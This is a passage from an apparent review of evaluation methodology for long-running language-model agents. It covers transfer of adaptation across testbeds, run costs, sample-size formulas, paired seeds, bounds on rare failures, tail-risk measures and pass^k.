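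Training experiments are less encouraging. Singh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on changed tasks from Endless Terminals. Its success rate on new changed tasks from that collection was 29.5%, compared with 11.1% after training only on unchanged tasks. On TB-Lite, the same training raised its success rate from 2.7% to only 5.0%.

Lv and colleagues found that training on one kind of change carried over even less to another. A model trained only on impossible tasks refused 99.2% of them but still lost 36.5 points when a tool redirected it. A model trained only on altered feedback lost 3.2 points when redirected but refused only 1.7% of the impossible tasks.

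*ERPBench* (2026) gives agents the same 100 business problems twice, once against fixed programs and once against other language models. An agent that does well against predictable rivals can lose its advantage when its rivals also adapt.

To find out how far adaptation carries over from one system to another, researchers would need to run the same agents, with the same harness, in several unlike testbeds, such as a company, a chemical plant and a cloud service. Each testbed would need matched runs with and without a change, and all would need the same three kinds of change: one that causes an error, one that shows only in the results, and one that the agent can find only by experimenting. The comparison should use the agent's loss beyond that of a reference policy, because otherwise a generally stronger model would lead in every testbed and its lead would look like evidence that adaptation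 carries over.

Checking whether agents rank similarly across systems would also take more models than most of these studies have used. With seven models, the correlation between two rankings needs to be at least about 0.79 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. If agents that handle silent changes well in the company also handle them well in the plant, one good test for each kind of change might be enough. If the rankings differ between systems, a business would have to test its agent on a copy of its own system, with the changes it expects there.

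## What runs cost and how many are needed

Builders of testbeds disagree about whether to spend a limited budget on a few long, detailed runs or on many short ones. CEO-Bench gives each model three runs of 500 days, and SRE-Marathon makes one run per application. By contrast, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks.

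Long runs can expose failures that take time to develop. In EnterpriseArena, most bankruptcies came after month 40, so a two-year version would have missed most of them. But a few runs give little evidence of how often a failure happens or which of two agents is better. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests each model once on each of 13 business scenarios and acknowledges that margins of error would require repeated runs.

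### Three kinds of cost

The cost of a simulated environment is mostly fixed. Once somebody has written the rules of a simulated shop, simulating another year of trading costs almost nothing. But testers have to host real software for every run. The 57 runs behind SRE-Marathon's main results, at a nominal 90 minutes each, took at least 85 hours on a working cluster.

The agent's computation can grow faster than the length of the run. If the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step, the model reads about ten times as much text in one 500-step run as in ten 50-step runs. Storing earlier text lowers the price of rereading it, but not to zero. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) cites a set of recorded runs in which such stored text made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost. Trimming the history avoids this growth, but the agent may lose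 information it needs.

Live tests add losses to the cost of a run. A single five-month run of Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco used up $40,000. Because of such losses, Liu and Li track resources, money and risk separately. For example, an agent can delete a customer's data with a command that costs a fraction of a cent.

### Charging the agent or reporting the bill

Some testbeds charge the agent for information. CEO-Bench charges for market research and *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* charges for enquiries, but neither charges for thinking. ReLiveGym's spending limit restricts thinking, but the agent gains nothing by spending less than the limit. SRE-Marathon only reports what the agent spent.

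Charging the agent tests whether it can tell when more information is worth the price, as a manager must. But the score then depends on the prices the designer sets. If a provider halved its fees, an agent in ReLiveGym could work for longer and might score higher without having improved. Jin and colleagues therefore keep prices fixed in their study. Reporting the bill instead lets readers apply their own prices, but doesn't show how the agent would behave if it had to limit its spending.

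Spending more has not reliably produced better results. The correlation between cost and score in ReLiveGym was between −0.22 and 0.09. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues paid $4.45 a run for a combination that scored 8.1 and $0.72 for one that scored 41.3. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found that GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for about the same reliability. Both models are now old, but with a price gap that large, the budget for one run of the more expensive model would cover 82 runs of the cheaper one.

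### Comparing two agents

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same agent, and δ the smallest difference between two agents that is worth detecting. Each agent then needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The factor of 2 is there because both agents' averages are uncertain. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs.

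Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses, each at two settings, and ran every combination ten times on the same 500 tasks. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes 9 runs (2 × 7.84 × 1.5²/2² = 8.8, rounded up), and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 (35.3, rounded up), which matches the published figures.

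Each of those runs covers all 500 tasks, so nine runs make 4,500 attempts. A simulated year of running a shop is one attempt, and its result can vary much more than the result of a 500-task run.

The variation persisted when Bjarnason and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next token. In one pair of attempts, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then differed by a few words. One attempt then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six older models tools that always returned the same answer to the same request. In that study, 60% of the divergences between repeated runs occurred in the first two steps. In a closed loop, an early difference also changes what the agent sees later, so long runs probably vary more than short ones.

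Suppose the results of a simulated year in a shop have a standard deviation of $2,000 between runs, and a company wants to detect a $1,000 difference between two agents. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 2,000²/1,000² = 62.7, so each agent needs 63 runs. At $20 a run, the 126 runs cost $2,520. A year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra cost $810, and at that price the comparison would cost about $102,000.

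### Sharing the luck

Running both agents on the same seeds can cut this bill. If one seed brings strong demand, both agents benefit, and the good luck cancels when the tester subtracts one profit from the other. With a correlation of ρ between the two agents' results on the same seed, the number of pairs needed is n(1 − ρ):

| Correlation | Pairs needed | Total runs | Cost at $20 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
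| 0 | 63 | 126 | $2,520 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 114 | $2,280 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 52 | $1,040 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 14 | $280 |

(The last row is slightly optimistic, because the formula treats the spread as known and a few pairs give only a rough estimate of it.)

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy and measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between paired runs. With 44 runs, the paired analysis gave a range of −0.052 to −0.027 for the effect on an index of wealth inequality. Treating the same runs as independent gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

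Fixing seeds may help much less with language-model agents. Sharma's seeds fixed every random event, including those in the learning process, but an environment's seed doesn't fix a language model's replies. GPT-5.6 Sol's three CEO-Bench runs all used the same seed, and their results ranged from a large profit to bankruptcy.

A small pilot can show whether pairing is worthwhile. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of eight schedules of random events and estimated the share of the variation that came from the schedule, called the luck share. The luck share equals the correlation between two runs of the same agent on the same schedule. It is also a reasonable first guess at the correlation between runs of two similar agents on the same schedule.

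The random events also have to stay aligned when the agents act differently. Sakib ties each random draw to a tool, record and repeat number, which serves the same purpose as CEO-Bench's separate streams of random numbers. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* draws fresh noise for every trial, so it loses most of the benefit of pairing.

Using only one seed has a cost of its own. If m runs share a seed and the luck share is λ, they provide as much information about an agent's average result as

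m/(1 + (m − 1)λ)

independent runs. With a luck share of 0.6, three runs on one seed are worth about 1.4. CEO-Bench's results could therefore be peculiar to seed 42. A better design would run both agents on each of many seeds.

### Why sixty faults are not sixty runs

One bad habit can affect an agent's response to every event in a long run, so counting each event as a separate test overstates the sample size. In one ReLiveGym run, for example, Qwen did nothing every time the timetable woke it. The formula above also applies here, with λ as the correlation between events in the same run. An SRE-Marathon run has about 60 faults. If λ is only 0.1, they count as 60/6.9, or about 9, independent faults.

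Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out the error for repeated attempts at the same tasks. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

τ²/M + q/(MN)

where τ² is the variance in true success rates between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks' success rates p. More attempts shrink only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, and even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would leave it at roughly 7.1.

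For a fixed number of runs, the variance is lowest when each run uses a different task or seed. This advice assumes that new conditions are easy to create. A new seed takes no work in a simulated shop, but a new kind of fault in real software can take days to build. Repeated runs on the same seed are still useful for measuring how much of the variance comes from luck.

### Failures that nobody has seen

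Averages say little about disasters, which may not occur at all in a small test. If an agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

An agent that completes 26 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 11%. One failure in the 26 would raise that upper bound to about 17%. Alhazmi's main model kept its simulated plant within limits in all 39 runs, so its failure rate under the tested conditions could still be as high as about 7%, if the runs were independent.

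Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which cost $60,000 at $20 each. The 26 pairs of runs that were enough to compare two agents' profits are far too few to show that either agent is safe.

Short tests can miss rare failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) made a tool fail at random with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, and stopped each test after at most 50 trials. None of the 90 tests at these rates contained a failure, so the results could not distinguish the three rates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failures never seen in development can become prominent once a model is in wide use. An agent that fails on 1 in 1,000 jobs will fail about 100 times in 100,000 jobs.

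### Averages, tails and repeated success

How much a disaster affects a score depends on the measure. Here are two invented agents that each ran a shop 100 times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in 94 ordinary runs | $6,000 each | $6,300 each |
| Profit in 5 bad runs | $1,000 each | $1,000 each |
| Profit in the last run | $1,000 | −$20,000 |
| Average | $5,700 | $5,772 |
| 5th percentile | $1,000 | $1,000 |
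| Average of the worst 5 runs | $1,000 | −$3,200 |
| Worst run | $1,000 | −$20,000 |

B has the higher average, and the 5th percentile is the same for both. B's disaster shows up only in the last two measures. The worst run is a poor basis for comparison because it tends to get worse with more runs. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster per run has a 77% chance of having none in 26 runs.

The average of the worst 5%, which *SHARP* (2026) formally defines as conditional value at risk, is steadier because it uses several runs. It still needs many runs, since 5% of 63 is only about three. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) applies the measure to the difference between a new program and a baseline on the same inputs. If the average of the worst 5% of these differences is an improvement, the program must also be better on average overall. *Agentic Trading* (2026) cautions that such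 measures assume a stable distribution of results, so a figure from a calm market may not hold in a crash.

Some tasks require an agent to succeed every time. For these, the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds on all k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals pᵏ. An agent with a 99% chance of running for a week without failure therefore has only a 59% chance of running for a year without one. A different measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits software repair, where someone can discard a bad patch, but not a plant where the first failure empties a vessel.

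Testers should work out pass^k for each task before averaging. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If all tasks were equally hard for the model, it would solve about 0.5% of them five times out of five. The actual figure was 15.5%, because the model could solve some tasks almost every time. Raising the observed success rate to the kth power also overstates reliability when there are few attempts. With eight successes in ten attempts, this method gives 33% for k = 5, while the unbiased estimate that Milletarì and Kundu use gives 22%.

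### Hard scenarios, restarts and cheap simulators

Concentrating trials on scenarios where failures are likely or serious can find more failures for the same money. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested this on 824 recorded trials of an airline agent in 70 scenarios. The method gives each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. It multiplies this score by an estimated chance of failure, with some randomness for exploration, and runs the scenario with the highest result. It refines the estimates after each trial. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly.

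The failure rate in such a test is too high by design. To correct it, a tester needs to know how common each scenario is in practice. Suppose supplier bankruptcies affect 1% of real months, and an agent fails in 20 of 100 runs with a bankruptcy and in none of 100 ordinary runs. The raw failure rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is 0.01 × 20% = 0.2%. The true rate could be much higher, because 100 ordinary runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3% in the other 99% of months.

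Reweighting can give badly wrong estimates if the test leaves out some kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies this problem for language models' responses. When a test rarely samples a kind of failure that is fairly common in real use, the few examples it finds get very large weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses.

Testers can also save the state of a run at a critical moment and continue from there many times. For single responses from a language model, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives extra continuations to partial responses that seem likely to end in a rare event. The same idea could work in a simulated business. If 10 of 100 runs come close to running out of cash, a tester could restart each of the 10 from that point 20 times. If 4 of the 200 continuations end in bankruptcy,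 the estimated overall rate is 10% × 2% = 0.2%. At that rate, a tester without restarts would need about 500 full runs to expect one bankruptcy.

This estimate misses any bankruptcy that happens without the chosen warning sign appearing first. The 200 continuations also come from only 10 histories, so they aren't independent.

Restarts can also make a comparison look more reliable than it is. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restarted agents from 12 failed command-line tasks and compared three remedies: retrying, checking the work and replacing the agent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, separate sets of trials agreed on the best remedy or remedies 85.4% of the time, but the chosen remedies succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The trials agreed because every remedy had failed, which counted as a three-way tie. Reports of such rankings should therefore include success rates.

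The third remedy is to make many runs in a cheap simulator and correct their average with a few matched runs in a costly one. Suppose 1,000 cheap runs average $6,000 in profit, and in 20 matched pairs the costly run earns $800 less on average. The corrected estimate is $5,200. If the standard deviation is $2,000 for profits and $900 for the paired differences, the standard error of this estimate is about $210, compared with about $450 from the 20 costly runs alone.

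The correction is valid only for the agent and conditions in the matched runs. A later agent that exploits a quirk of the cheap simulator would need a different correction. The method also doesn't help much with rare disasters, because 20 costly runs are unlikely to contain any.

### Choosing between long and short runs

The choice between many short runs and a few long ones depends largely on how the risk of failure changes during a run. If the risk is constant, ten 50-day runs provide as much evidence about failure as one 500-day run, and they also provide ten separate histories and may cost less. If the risk rises as debts or outdated notes build up, even a large number of short runs will miss the most important failures.

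Existing results suggest that run length often affects how well agents do. EnterpriseArena had bankruptcies late in its runs. In SRE-Marathon, ReAct scored lower in long runs than in short ones, though other conditions also differed. Most testbeds have too few runs to measure how the risk of failure changes over time.

One large experiment could show whether a few complete runs or many shorter ones work better for a given testbed at the same total cost. Researchers would run several agents for the full length on at least 60 shared seeds and record when each failure happened. They could then repeatedly draw small samples of each kind from these data, cutting runs off early to make the shorter ones. The better design is the one whose samples more often reproduce the full experiment's ranking and failure rates. Agents might plan differently if they knew a run would be short, so some of the short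 runs would have to be run separately instead of cut from complete ones.

Until someone does this, a sensible compromise is to compare agents on many seeds, using runs just long enough to show the consequences of their main decisions, and to save some of the budget for full-length runs. A few full-length runs can't justify unsupervised use even if they all go well, but a single severe failure in them is enough to rule it out.
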